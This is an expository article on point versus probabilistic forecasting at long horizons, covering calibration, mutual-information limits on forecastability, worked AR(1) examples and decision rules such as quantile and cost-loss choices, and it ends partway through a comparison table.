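# Point and Probabilistic Forecasts at Long Horizons, and How the Use of a Forecast Decides Between Them

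## Point forecasts, probability forecasts and the forecast horizon

Forecasting means using what one knows today to make statements about future values, such as temperatures, sales or election results. A point forecast gives a single number for the future value, while a probabilistic forecast gives probabilities for the values or categories that may occur. The horizon, or lead time, is the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it describes. The usefulness of a point forecast depends heavily on its horizon.

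Weather services publish both point and probability forecasts. For tomorrow they usually give a number, say a high of 21 °C. It will probably be off by a degree or two, which hardly matters to someone choosing a coat. For next month, NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, gives probabilities instead of a temperature. On the third Thursday of each month its Climate Prediction Center publishes the chances that the coming month's average temperature will fall in the top, middle or bottom third of the 1991–2020 record at each place. If the outlook gives the Southwest a 40% chance of a warm October, the forecasters by convention leave the middle, near-normal third at its long-run 33.3%, and the remaining 26.7% goes to a cool October.

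A warm October is then the most likely of the three outcomes, but a forecast that "October will be warm" would still be wrong six times in ten. The outlook also gives no estimate of how warm the month will be. A darker colour on NOAA's map means a higher chance, though people easily misread it as a bigger departure from normal. The forecasters never set any category below 3.3%, so a cold winter remains possible even when a warm one has an 80% chance. Where they have no reason to favour any outcome, they leave the map white to show "equal chances" of one third each.

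### What a point forecast summarises

A point forecast is one number that the forecaster has picked, at least in principle, from a whole distribution of possible values. In their survey *Beyond Point Forecasts*, Besher, Pathak and colleagues (2026) write this distribution as $p(y_{T+h} \mid y_1, \dots, y_T)$, the distribution of the value $h$ steps ahead given everything observed up to time $T$. Point forecasts, prediction intervals and quantiles all summarize it.

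A point forecast is usually the mean or the median of the forecast distribution. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) explains that the mean is the best number to issue if the penalty for a miss is the squared error, and the median is the best if the penalty is the absolute error. A forecaster asked only for a "best" prediction might reasonably report either. The two are equal when the distribution is symmetric but can be far apart when it is skewed. In Gneiting's simulation of a volatile asset price, the median is 0.455 times the mean, so two forecasters who both know the process perfectly could issue numbers that differ by a factor of more than two without either making a mistake.

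Weather forecasters face the same problem. They run a model many times from slightly different starting states to produce a set of runs called an ensemble. *Basic ensemble Products*, a guide from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), recommends the ensemble mean for temperature and pressure, which have roughly symmetric distributions, and suggests that the median may be more useful for wind speed and rain, which have skewed ones.

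Even temperature forecasts can have two-peaked distributions. Bertossa, Hitchcock and colleagues (2021), in *Bimodality in ensemble forecasts of 2 m temperature*, found them in ECMWF's 50-member forecasts of near-surface air temperature, which run 46 days ahead. In one case in the Southern Ocean, some runs cluster near the freezing point of water, which suggests open sea, while others cluster at a colder value, where sea ice could be insulating the air from the warmer water below. The ensemble mean falls in the gap between the clusters. Over some continental regions the peaks are up to 15 °C apart, and the probability density at a peak can be four times the density at the trough.

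A single number can be a very poor forecast, as a made-up example shows. Suppose half of the probability lies in a bell curve around 0 °C and half in another around −12 °C, each with a standard deviation of 2 °C. The mean is −6 °C, but the chance that the temperature is within one degree of it is about 0.6%. Adding an error bar makes the forecast worse in one respect, because a single bell curve with the same mean and overall spread peaks at −6 °C and puts that chance at nearly 13%. The median is no safer, because it is also −6 °C, and if the odds shift to 60:40 in favour of the warm cluster, it jumps to about −2 °C, while the mean moves only to −4.8 °C.

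Over many time steps, point forecasts mislead in a less obvious way. People tend to join the numbers with a line and read it as the expected course of events. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) point out in *Foundation Model Forecasts* that the line is a series of separate averages, one for each time step. Averaging removes the fast ups and downs that every real course would have, so the line is smoother than anything that will happen. This smoothness is mathematically correct, but it means the line is not a realistic scenario.

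### Forms of probabilistic forecast

Probabilities come in several forms, and a user can do different things with each.

A quantile forecast gives values that the outcome should fall below with stated probabilities. If the 10% quantile for Friday's high is 14 °C and the 90% quantile is 24 °C, the range from 14 to 24 °C is an 80% prediction interval.

A full distribution for each time step lets the user calculate the probability that the value at that step will fall within any given range. *Choice under uncertainty*, a chapter of an online textbook on demand forecasting, gives the example of a product whose forecast demand has a normal distribution with mean 500 and standard deviation 20. The probability of demand between 490 and 510 is then 38.3%, and a 95% interval runs from 460.8 to 539.2.

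Category probabilities cover a few classes of outcome, such as NOAA's below-, near- and above-normal thirds. They are coarse, but a forecaster with only weak information can still shift them without overstating what is known.

Sampled paths are simulated courses of the whole period. A fruit grower with 1,000 simulated weeks of temperature can estimate the probability of three frosts in a row by counting the weeks that contain them and dividing by 1,000. Separate distributions for each night don't give that probability without some assumption about how one night's weather depends on the last. Perez-Diaz and colleagues reviewed time-series foundation models, which developers pretrain on many series so that they can forecast new ones without further training. Two-thirds of the models they reviewed produce only point forecasts or a parametric distribution, such as a normal curve, for each step.

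### Horizon, baselines and skill

An error of 3 °C is excellent for a forecast three weeks ahead but poor for one made a day ahead. Judging a forecast requires a baseline, an easily produced forecast to compare it with.

Climatology, a term from meteorology, is the long-run distribution of outcomes used as a forecast, regardless of current conditions. NOAA's "equal chances" is an example. The single-number version of climatology is the historical average. The naive forecast repeats the last value, so the forecast for tomorrow is today's value. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from one season earlier, so the forecast for next Wednesday's sales is last Wednesday's sales. According to *Low-hanging fruit*, another chapter of the same textbook, no method can beat the historical average when values scatter randomly around a fixed level. The same is true of the naive forecast for a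 random walk, where each value is the previous one plus noise, and of the seasonal naive forecast when each value is the one a season earlier plus noise. The chapter also cites a finding by Morlidge that, across several businesses, half of the forecasts did not improve on the naive one.

Skill is the improvement of a forecast's score over that of a stated baseline. It is usually given as one minus the ratio of the forecast's error to the baseline's error. If the forecast misses by 2 °C on average and the baseline, climatology, misses by 4 °C, the skill is 0.5. Zero means no improvement, and a negative value means the baseline scored better.

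Forecasts lose skill at long horizons, which is a more accurate description than the common claim that their accuracy "collapses". Suppose that in a stable climate, the temperature at some place, with the seasonal cycle removed, varies around its normal value with a standard deviation of 4 °C. Forecasting the normal value every day, known as a climatology forecast, gives a root-mean-square error of 4 °C, whether the forecast is for tomorrow or a year from now. A forecaster with a good model might have an error of 1.5 °C for tomorrow and 3 °C for a week ahead. At some longer horizon the error reaches 4 °C and stays there, because the possible outcomes don't spread any further. By then the forecaster has no current information that bears on the date, so the forecast has zero skill relative to climatology.

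Real ensembles go through a similar sequence. Bertossa and colleagues divide most atmospheric forecasts into three periods. Just after the start, the runs still cluster tightly around the true state. In the middle period they spread and may form two groups, and in the late period the ensemble approaches the climatological distribution.

At long range, the choice of baseline can make a forecast look much better than it is. In the same imaginary climate, the error of a naive forecast for a distant date is the difference between two unrelated days. The variance of that difference is twice the variance of one day, so the typical error levels off at about 5.7 °C. A forecaster who knows only the long-run average therefore has a skill of about 0.29 against the naive forecast at any distant horizon. Long-range skill against a naive baseline is thus weak evidence that a forecaster can predict anything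 beyond the average.

Errors can also exceed the climatological level. A model that keeps projecting last week's heat into next month will do worse than a forecast of the long-run average, so its skill will be negative. Some series have no stable long-run spread. In a random walk with steps of standard deviation 1, the typical error of the best possible forecast is 10 after 100 steps and 20 after 400, and it grows without limit. Before asking where a forecast loses its skill, one has to know whether the series has a stable long-run spread.

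### Calibration and sharpness

Skill can be calculated for probability forecasts as well as point forecasts, using scores designed for them. Probability forecasts also have two properties of their own, calibration and sharpness. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) defines calibration as the statistical consistency between the predicted distributions and the observations, and sharpness as the concentration of the predicted distributions, so only calibration depends on what happens. In the plainer terms of *Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues), a method is calibrated if events with a stated probability p occur with frequency p, and sharp if its prediction intervals are on average shorter than those from a naive method such as climatology.

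A simulation in the 2007 paper separates the two properties. On each of 10,000 occasions, the computer draws a number μ, which stands for the current state of the atmosphere, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The ideal forecaster knows μ and issues that second distribution. The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always issues a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2.

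A calibration check records, for each occasion, the probability that the forecaster gave to values at or below the outcome. If the distributions are right, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The climatological forecaster passes this check as well as the ideal one does. Both could issue 80% intervals that contain the outcome 80% of the time, though the climatological intervals would be about 40% wider. According to *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019), a climatological forecast and a perfect weather model's forecast differ only in the information behind them. Passing the check also doesn't guarantee that the distributions are right. Two other forecasters in the simulation had deliberately distorted distributions, yet their probabilities were spread almost evenly.

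Suppose a client of the two forecasters must take a precaution on days when the outcome will exceed 2. The climatological forecaster reports a 7.9% chance every day, which is correct as a long-run frequency but gives the client no reason to treat one day differently from another. The ideal forecaster reports 31% on a day when μ is 1.5 and 0.1% on a day when μ is −1. So a forecast can be perfectly calibrated and still useless for deciding when to act. The constant 7.9% might be enough for an engineer who has to decide once how strong to build something that will stand for decades. A forecast can also be calibrated for the wrong quantity. NOAA's thirds for October describe the whole month, so they are of little help to a couple choosing which Saturday to hold an outdoor wedding.

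A forecast can also have the opposite fault of being sharp but not calibrated. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) gives the example of a forecaster who puts all the probability on one number, whose forecast is perfectly sharp but may be far from the outcome. A point forecast that the user treats as certain is a forecast of this kind. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend making the distributions as sharp as possible subject to calibration. The 2020 paper proves that this is the same as minimising the expected loss if, whenever the forecaster issues a particular distribution, the outcomes on those occasions follow it. Real forecasts often fall short of this strict standard, and then the ranking is less clear. A sharp, somewhat biased forecast can have a smaller squared error than climatology, and a sensible user might prefer it.

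### How the use of a forecast enters

*Choice under uncertainty* describes a baker who expects to sell 500 bagels, with a standard deviation of 80. A bagel costs 10 cents to make and sells for $1.50. Baking 500 would leave the baker short on half the days. Since a missed sale costs $1.40 and a leftover bagel only 10 cents, the right number is about 618. The baker still needs a single number, but has to work it out from the distribution and the costs, and the accuracy of the 500 matters little.

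The baker's horizon is one day, and the distribution is narrow enough to be very useful. As the horizon grows, a point forecast eventually loses its skill. A probability forecast may remain useful for some decisions beyond that point, until it too only reproduces the long-run record. Before asking for a forecast, it helps to know the horizon at which each of these happens and which decisions the gap between them affects.

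There are four main kinds of evidence, each with a weakness. Mathematical arguments establish what the best possible forecaster could know, under assumptions that a real series may not meet. Researchers also hide the last part of a recorded series from a model and compare its forecasts with what followed. They can test thousands of series this way, but the outcomes already exist, and information about them can leak into the model's design. Forecasts issued in advance and scored later avoid that problem, but a ten-year forecast takes ten years to score. Decision tests use the forecasts to make a choice that has costs, like the baker's, and compare the losses. They come closest to measuring what users care about, but their results depend on the costs that the researchers assume.

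## Theory: how much can be known at each horizon

Suppose a meter records some quantity every hour, and each value is 0.9 times the one before plus random noise:

$$Y_{t+1} = 0.9\,Y_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

The noise is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 0.19, which keeps the long-run standard deviation of the series at 1. The long-run average is 0, and the series is above 1 about 16% of the time. The meter now reads 2, which is unusually high, and someone needs to know whether the reading will still be above 1 later. Real series are messier, but the best possible forecast for this one has an exact formula at every horizon, so we can calculate how much anyone could know about each future hour.

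### The forecast hour by hour

One hour ahead, the value will be 1.8 plus noise, so the forecast distribution is normal with mean 1.8 and variance 0.19. Over the second hour the mean shrinks again, to 1.62. The first hour's noise shrinks too, which multiplies its variance by 0.81, and the second hour adds fresh noise with variance 0.19, for a total of 0.344. Repeating this step $h$ times gives

$$\text{mean} = 2(0.9^h), \qquad \text{variance} = 0.19\,(1 + 0.81 + \dots + 0.81^{h-1}) = 1 - 0.9^{2h}.$$

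*Predictability in a changing climate* (DelSole and Tippett, 2017) derives the same result for any starting value and any multiplier between −1 and 1. The long-run variance is 1, so the missing part, $0.9^{2h}$, is the share of the variance that the present reading accounts for, called the explained variance or $R^2$.

| Hours ahead | Point forecast (mean) | Standard deviation | Explained variance | Information (nats) | Chance of exceeding 1 |
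|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.830 | 97% |
| 6 | 1.06 | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.166 | 53% |
| 12 | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.080 | 0.042 | 33% |
| 24 | 0.16 | 0.997 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 20% |
| 48 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00004 | 0.00002 | 16% |
| Long run | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 16% |

The point forecast falls from 1.06 at hour 6 to 0.96 at hour 7, so a user who compares it with the threshold of 1 would expect the reading to be above 1 up to hour 6 and below 1 from then on. The probability of exceeding 1 falls only from 53% to 48% between those two hours. At 12 hours the point forecast is well below the threshold, but the chance of exceeding it is still twice the base rate.

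### Log loss, entropy and mutual information

The information column is based on log loss, a way of scoring probabilities. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, or of the probability density if the quantity is continuous. It is measured in nats, and lower is better.

Log loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true probabilities. If the correct probability that the reading will exceed 1 in 24 hours is 20%, a forecaster who gives 20% has a loss of 1.61 if it happens and 0.22 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.500. One who gives the base rate of 16% averages 0.506, which is hardly worse. A forecaster who treats the point forecast of 0.16 as near-proof that the reading will stay below 1, and so gives a 1% chance, averages 0.93.

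Entropy is the average log loss of someone who reports the correct distribution. It measures the uncertainty that remains even with perfect use of what is known. For a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, it is $\tfrac12 \ln(2\pi e \sigma^2)$. The long-run distribution of the hourly series has an entropy of 1.419 nats. Conditional entropy takes account of known information. Given the present reading, it is 0.589 nats for the next hour and 1.253 nats for six hours ahead.

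Mutual information is the difference between the two entropies, and it measures how much knowing the present reduces uncertainty about the future. In the hourly series, it is $-\tfrac12 \ln(1 - 0.9^{2h})$ at a horizon of $h$ hours. Six hours ahead, it is 1.419 − 1.253 = 0.166 nats. Changing the unit of measurement changes the entropies of a continuous quantity but not their difference.

Catt (2026), in *On the Limits of Prediction*, uses these quantities to set a ceiling on every forecasting method. Write $p^*$ for the true distribution of the future value given what the forecaster knows, and $q$ for the distribution the forecaster issues. The forecaster's loss, $-\ln q$, equals $-\ln p^* + \ln(p^*/q)$. The average of the first term is the conditional entropy. The average of the second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $q$ to $p^*$, which is zero if the two distributions are the same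 and positive otherwise. So

$$\text{expected log loss} = \text{conditional entropy} + \text{the method's own error}.$$

A forecaster who always issues climatology has an expected loss equal to the ordinary entropy. Subtracting a method's expected loss from this entropy shows that its gain over climatology is the mutual information minus the method's own error. The largest possible gain is therefore the mutual information, and only the true distribution achieves it. Catt credits this identity to earlier work by DelSole on climate prediction, and adds a calculation of the largest possible gain at each horizon, which gives a curve called the forecastability profile.

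Three forecasters could all issue the correct mean for the hourly series six hours ahead, 1.06, and still have very different losses. Suppose the first also gives the correct standard deviation, 0.85, and so gains the full 0.166 nats over climatology on average. The second uses the long-run standard deviation of 1 and gains 0.141 nats, or 85% of what is available. The third keeps the one-hour standard deviation of 0.44 and loses 0.724 nats more than the first, for a total loss of 1.98, compared with 1.42 for climatology. All three have the lowest possible squared error, so a test of the point forecasts alone wouldn't distinguish them.

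At 24 hours, no method could gain more than 0.003 nats from past readings. In this series, older readings add nothing once the latest one is known, so only a new source of information could raise this ceiling. Pinsker's inequality, which Catt also applies, converts the ceiling into probabilities. On average over starting points, knowing the present reading moves the probability of any event 24 hours ahead by at most about 4 percentage points from its base rate. At 48 hours the limit is about 0.3 points.

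Mutual information equals the largest possible gain only for log loss. For squared error and other common scores it gives a bound, which can be loose, according to *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (Catt, 2026). If everything is normally distributed, as here, the mutual information is $-\tfrac12\ln(1-R^2)$, so log loss and squared error rank horizons in the same order. Mutual information is also an average over all the readings the meter might show. Measured by the same divergence, the six-hour distribution differs from climatology by 0.59 nats from the present reading of 2, but would differ by only 0.025 nats from a reading of 0.

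### Which horizons are worth forecasting

Mutual information in the hourly series never reaches exactly zero, so a forecaster has to choose a threshold below which it is too small to be useful. Catt defines the informative horizon set as the horizons at which the mutual information exceeds this threshold, $\varepsilon$, which can be based on, for example, the cost of building a model. For the hourly series, the set is hours 1 to 11 with a threshold of 0.05 nats and hours 1 to 18 with a threshold of 0.01 nats.

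The set of informative horizons can have gaps. In Catt's schematic example of a monthly series with a strong yearly pattern, it contains months 1 to 4 and 11 to 13 but not months 5 to 10. A forecaster who stopped at the first uninformative horizon, month 5, would miss months 11 to 13. Adding an outside indicator that is related to the series six to eight months ahead brings months 6 to 8 into the set, so the set depends on both the series and the available information.

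An exact calculation by Catt shows how the gap arises. It uses a monthly series in which each value depends on the previous month with weight 0.5 and on the same month a year earlier with weight 0.8. The latest value, which is all the forecaster sees, provides 0.14 nats of information about the value one month ahead, 0.0004 six months ahead and about 0.5 twelve months ahead, with smaller peaks at 24 and 36 months.

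The same thing can happen with hourly data that follow a daily pattern. If electricity demand is unusually high at 6 p.m. today, it may well be unusually high at 6 p.m. tomorrow, but today's 6 p.m. demand may have little to do with demand at 9 a.m. tomorrow. A forecaster who uses only the latest reading can therefore predict better 24 hours ahead than 15 hours ahead.

This advantage disappears if the forecaster uses the whole record. At 6 p.m. the forecaster already has today's 9 a.m. reading, taken exactly 24 hours before the target. In general, a forecaster 15 hours before the target knows everything that was known 24 hours before it, and more. Patton and Timmermann (2011), in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds*, use this reasoning to show that, in a series with stable statistical properties, the squared error of the best forecast cannot fall as the horizon grows.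 They turned this result into a test of real forecasts and found that the US Federal Reserve's forecasts of growth and inflation departed from the ideal in ways that conventional tests often missed.

The argument also applies to mutual information. In Catt's monthly model, a forecaster who sees the last 13 months has about 0.51 nats of information about the value six months ahead, where the latest value alone gave almost none. One month ahead, the older values raise the information from 0.14 to 0.65 nats. Twelve months ahead, they add almost nothing, because the latest value is already the one from a year before the target. With these weights, the pattern is the reverse of Catt's description, in which the loss from ignoring older values is negligible at short horizons and large at seasonal ones.

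So if a method does better at 24 hours than at 15, it may be ignoring older readings, or the hours it is forecasting may differ in difficulty. How much information a forecast contains also depends on the baseline. DelSole and Tippett count regular daily and yearly cycles as part of climatology, so a forecaster gets no credit for predicting that summer will be warmer than winter, only for predicting departures from the usual pattern for the hour.

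### What remains when the mean is no help

In the hourly series, the present reading is useful no further ahead for a probabilistic forecast than for a point forecast. The best point forecast $h$ hours ahead reduces the squared error by a fraction $0.9^{2h}$, and at long horizons the mutual information is close to half that fraction, so both shrink by about 19% with each extra hour. The 20% chance at 24 hours is more useful than the point forecast of 0.16 mainly because it includes the base rate.

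A probabilistic forecast can do more than a point forecast when something other than the mean is predictable. Suppose the same meter reads 0 instead of 2. The point forecast then equals the historical average, 0, at every horizon, so it has no skill from this starting point. But the chance of exceeding 1 is about 1% one hour ahead and 12% six hours ahead, compared with 16% in the long run. All of the information is in the spread of the distribution, which starts narrow and widens with the horizon.

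In some series, current conditions never affect the mean. Suppose another series always has an expected value of 0 but alternates between calm periods with a standard deviation of 0.5 and turbulent ones with a standard deviation of about 1.32, each half of the time. The overall standard deviation is 1. If the current period can be recognised and will last until the target date, the chance that the value then exceeds 2 is 0.003% in a calm period and 6.5% in a turbulent one. The explained variance is zero, and no point forecast of the mean could do better than the historical average.

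Distributions with the same mean and standard deviation can differ in skew. An exponential distribution shifted to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has a long upper tail and a 5% chance of exceeding 2. Its mirror image has a long lower tail and can never exceed 1. If current conditions indicate which of the two applies, a probability forecast can show this, but a mean with an error bar cannot. A mean with an error bar also cannot show that a distribution has two peaks, as in the sea-ice case that Bertossa and colleagues found.

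Mutual information includes predictable changes in a distribution's spread and shape, which explained variance misses. Catt points out that treating a series as normal gives a lower bound on the information in any series with the same correlations over time. *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?*, a 2007 Bank of Canada paper, defines the limit of useful forecasting as the horizon beyond which forecasts add nothing to the long-run mean. The spread of a series might still be predictable beyond that limit. Skew or two peaks that are present in all conditions add no skill, because they are already part of climatology.

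### The limit at climatology

When the mutual information is zero, the conditional entropy equals the ordinary entropy. Climatology's expected log loss equals this entropy, and no other distribution can have a lower one. DelSole and Tippett call a variable unpredictable in this case, when it is independent of the available observations and its forecast distribution is therefore the same as its climatological distribution.

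An unpredictable event can still have a correct forecast. A coin toss is unpredictable because nothing the forecaster observes beforehand changes the probability of heads, but "50% heads" is a correct forecast. Similarly, the forecast for the hourly series a month from now is a 16% chance of exceeding 1. A point forecast of 0 for the same hour is also correct, as a forecast of the mean, but it leaves out how often the series exceeds 1.

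DelSole and Tippett also prove that the information about the starting state cannot increase with lead time if the present state contains everything relevant about the past, as it does in physical models of weather and climate. How fast it declines depends on the system. They cite estimates that small errors in the state of the atmosphere double about every 1.8 days, which suggests a limit of around two weeks for weather forecasts. Parts of the climate system that change more slowly, such as sea surface temperature and soil moisture, remain predictable for longer and can influence the weather beyond a month.

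Climatology itself may change. If greenhouse gases warm a region, the right long-run distribution for a date 20 years ahead differs from the one in the historical record. DelSole and Tippett call this forced predictability and measure it by the divergence between the two climatologies. For normal distributions with equal variance, the divergence is the squared shift in the mean divided by twice the variance. A shift of half a standard deviation gives 0.125 nats, about as much as the present reading of the hourly series gives seven hours ahead. That shift would raise the chance of a value more than one standard deviation above the old mean from 16% to 31%. Because the shift can grow with time, total predictability relative to today's climate can rise with the horizon even as the information from the starting state fades.

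A forecast for a distant date should use the climatology for that date, which may differ from the average of the past. A series with no stable long-run spread, such as a random walk, has no climatology.

### Grouping outcomes into categories

Long-range forecasters often replace a full distribution with a few categories, as NOAA does with its thirds. This can never add information. Let $X$ be what the forecaster knows, $Y$ the future value and $C$ its category. Since $Y$ determines $C$, the information that $X$ gives about $Y$ splits into two parts:

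$$I(Y;X) = I(C;X) + I(Y;X \mid C).$$

The last term is the information about where $Y$ falls within its category. It cannot be negative, so $I(C;X)$ is at most $I(Y;X)$. This is a case of the data processing inequality, under which processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about something else. Catt applies the same inequality to the forecaster's inputs, where summarising or shortening the record can lower the ceiling but never raise it.

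For the hourly series six hours ahead, the full distribution has 0.166 nats of information on average over starting points. Dividing the outcomes into three equally likely categories keeps about 0.127 nats, or roughly three quarters. Using only two, above 1 and not above 1, keeps about 0.067 nats, or 40%. The amount of information kept depends on where the boundaries lie as well as how many there are.

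The grouped forecast may still be easier to use. Someone who only needs to know whether the reading will exceed 1 loses nothing relevant by having two categories, and one probability is easier to communicate than a curve. Grouping can also reduce the effect of a forecaster's errors. The forecaster with the correct mean but a much too narrow spread does worse than climatology when scored on the whole distribution. But from a reading of 2, that forecaster gives a 56% chance of exceeding 1 in six hours, close to the correct 53%. The error in the spread has little effect here because the threshold is close to the mean. It has a larger effect from a reading of 0, where the same forecaster would give 1% and the correct figure is 12%.

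Averaging over a week, unlike grouping the outcomes at a single moment, changes the quantity being forecast, and the new quantity may have a larger predictable share.

### A test on monthly series

Forecasters have to estimate mutual information from a limited record, since its true value is unknown. Catt (2026), in *The Knowable Future*, tested whether such estimates indicate in advance which series will be easy to forecast. The test used 47,992 monthly series from the M4 competition, a 2018 contest among forecasting methods on business, economic and demographic data.

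For each series and each horizon from 1 to 18 months, Catt estimated the mutual information between values that many months apart. The estimates used only the training data, which excluded the last 18 months. Catt then compared them with the errors of several forecasting methods, including exponential smoothing (a standard statistical method) and N-BEATS (a neural network trained on all the series together). To make series of different sizes comparable, Catt divided each absolute error by the average absolute error of a seasonal naive forecast on the training data.

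Series with more estimated information tended to have smaller errors, but the relationship was weak. The rank correlation between information and accuracy was about 0.11 to 0.13, so differences in information account for less than 2% of the variation in the accuracy rankings. Shuffling the estimates at random never produced a correlation this large, so it is unlikely to be chance. The median error was 29 to 37% lower in the top tenth of series by information than in the bottom tenth. The estimate could help someone with thousands of series decide which to examine first, but it is a poor guide to the accuracy of any single series.

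An earlier version of the paper reported much stronger relationships, with rank correlations between −0.52 and −0.66 for weekly, hourly, quarterly and yearly series. The correlations are negative because that version compared information with error. It used only 1,350 series and a percentage error that the later version rejects as potentially misleading. The results are not directly comparable, but the later, weaker ones come from a far larger sample and a better measure of error.

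The estimates are also too rough to reliably distinguish a small amount of remaining information from none at long horizons. On artificial series of 240 values, where the true information was known, their average error was 0.027 nats, and it was 0.065 nats when only 30 pairs of values were available. The hourly series has 0.042 nats left at 12 hours and 0.003 at 24.

Catt's estimate uses a single past value, so a series with a low figure might still be predictable from older values, related series or outside information, just as the older months helped in the seasonal model. A high figure may partly reflect a trend, because Catt did not remove trends before estimating. The results cover only monthly data, and a correlation does not establish that more information causes smaller errors.

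Catt scored only point forecasts, which is the main gap in the test for choosing between point and probabilistic forecasts. The theorem concerns the log loss of whole distributions, which the test did not measure. The test therefore cannot show whether probabilistic forecasts come close to the ceiling, or whether they keep any skill at horizons where point forecasts have lost theirs.

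## Theory: which decisions need more than one number

The best forecast of the hourly meter twelve hours ahead is a normal distribution with mean 0.56 and standard deviation 0.96. Some people who depend on the meter need only the mean, some need a different number from the same distribution, and some need information that forecasts for single hours don't contain. What each person needs depends on the consequences of their mistakes.

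Decision theory offers one rule for all of them. For each possible action, work out what it would cost under every outcome, average those costs using the forecast probabilities, and choose the action with the lowest average. Gneiting writes the rule as

$$\hat a = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_F\, L(a, Y),$$

where $F$ is the forecast distribution, $Y$ is the future value and $L(a, Y)$ is the cost of action $a$ if $Y$ occurs. Statisticians call the chosen action the Bayes act. In principle the rule uses all of $F$, but for many kinds of cost most of $F$ drops out of the calculation.

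### When the mean is enough

Suppose the meter shows how far electricity demand is above or below normal, and an operator has to set the supply for a future hour in advance. If a mismatch costs the square of the gap between supply $a$ and demand $Y$, the average cost is

$$\mathbb{E}(a - Y)^2 = (a - \mu)^2 + \sigma^2,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the forecast distribution. The operator controls only the first term, which is zero when supply equals the mean. Two forecasters who agree on the mean but disagree about the spread would lead the operator to the same choice, so a point forecast of the mean loses nothing. The spread matters only for a different decision, such as whether to buy a battery that would remove the mismatch altogether, because the operator then has to compare its price with $\sigma^2$.

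The mean is also enough when the cost of each action rises in a straight line with the outcome. Suppose a customer can pay either a monthly fee of £40 plus 20p per unit of electricity or no fee and 30p per unit. The first tariff is cheaper above 400 units. If the customer uses 100 units in three months out of four and 1,500 in the fourth, mean use is 450 units, so the first tariff is cheaper on average (£130 a month against £135). A forecast of the median, 100 units, would lead the customer to choose the wrong tariff.

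### When shortage and surplus cost different amounts

An operator usually loses more by running short than by having too much. Suppose each missing unit costs 3 and each surplus unit costs 1. Adding a little more supply saves 3 per unit if demand exceeds supply and wastes 1 per unit if it doesn't. This is worthwhile as long as three times the probability of a shortage exceeds the probability of a surplus. The operator should therefore stop adding supply when the probability that demand falls below it reaches 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. That level of supply is the 75% quantile of demand. In general, the right quantile is the cost of a missing unit divided by the sum of the two costs. For the baker in the first section, that is 1.40/1.50, or roughly the 93% quantile.

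The table gives the operator's average cost for three ways of setting supply when the starting meter reading is 2. In the last column, the operator ignores the meter and always supplies 0.67, the 75% quantile of the long-run record.

| Hours ahead | Mean | 75% quantile | Cost if supply = mean | Cost if supply = 75% quantile | Cost if supply = long-run 75% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 2.09 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 3.38 |
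| 6 | 1.06 | 1.63 | 1.35 | 1.08 | 1.88 |
| 12 | 0.56 | 1.21 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.43 |
| 24 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 1.59 | 1.27 | 1.28 |

Supplying the mean costs about a quarter more than supplying the quantile at every horizon, and the difference grows from 0.14 to 0.32 as the distribution widens. From hour 11 on, an operator who ignores the meter and supplies the quantile of the long-run record does better than one who uses the meter and supplies a perfect forecast of the mean.

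This operator still needs only one number, but the forecaster has to know which one. Gneiting therefore argues that anyone requesting a point forecast should either name the summary they want, such as the mean or a particular quantile, or disclose in advance the score they will use to judge it.

In Gneiting's simulation, which forecaster ranks first depends on the error measure. Three forecasters predict a volatile asset price on 100,000 days. The statistician knows the process and forecasts the true mean each day, while the optimist always forecasts 5 and the pessimist always forecasts 0.05. The statistician has the lowest average squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist has a slightly lower average absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 against 0.97, and an average absolute percentage error about one eighteenth as large. The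 optimist ranks first if the evaluator divides the absolute error by the forecast instead of the outcome.

The ranking makes sense again if we add a fourth forecaster, who has the same knowledge as the statistician but learns the error measure in advance and issues the best number for it. This forecaster equals the statistician on squared error and beats all three on the other measures. But for absolute percentage error, the best number is barely above zero, because a forecast that is too low cannot miss by more than 100%. In three of the four business surveys that Gneiting cites, between 44% and 52% of respondents used this measure.

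Banks often want the conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in, say, the worst 5% of cases. Gneiting shows that no scoring function makes this number the best one to report when it is forecast on its own.

### When the choice is whether to protect

Many decisions are a choice between acting and not acting, such as whether to grit a road. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* analyses them with the cost-loss model, which dates from the early twentieth century. Protection costs $C$ whether or not the bad event happens, and a user who doesn't protect loses $L$ if it does. If the event has probability $p$, not protecting costs $pL$ on average, so the user should protect when $p$ exceeds $C/L$, the cost-loss ratio. In an example from Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* (2014), protection costs a tenth of the loss, so the user should act whenever the probability is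 above 10%, even when the event probably won't happen.

A user with no forecast compares the same ratio with the event's long-run frequency, and so either always protects or never does.

Suppose the bad event is a meter reading above 1, which happens about 16% of the time, and the meter now reads 2. The table compares the coming hours a user should protect with those the user would protect by acting only when the point forecast exceeds 1 or by relying on climatology.

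| Cost-loss ratio | Using probabilities | Using the point forecast | Using climatology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Hours 1 to 2 | Hours 1 to 6 | Never |
| 0.5 | Hours 1 to 6 | Hours 1 to 6 | Never |
| 0.25 | Hours 1 to 16 | Hours 1 to 6 | Never |
| 0.1 | Every hour | Hours 1 to 6 | Every hour |

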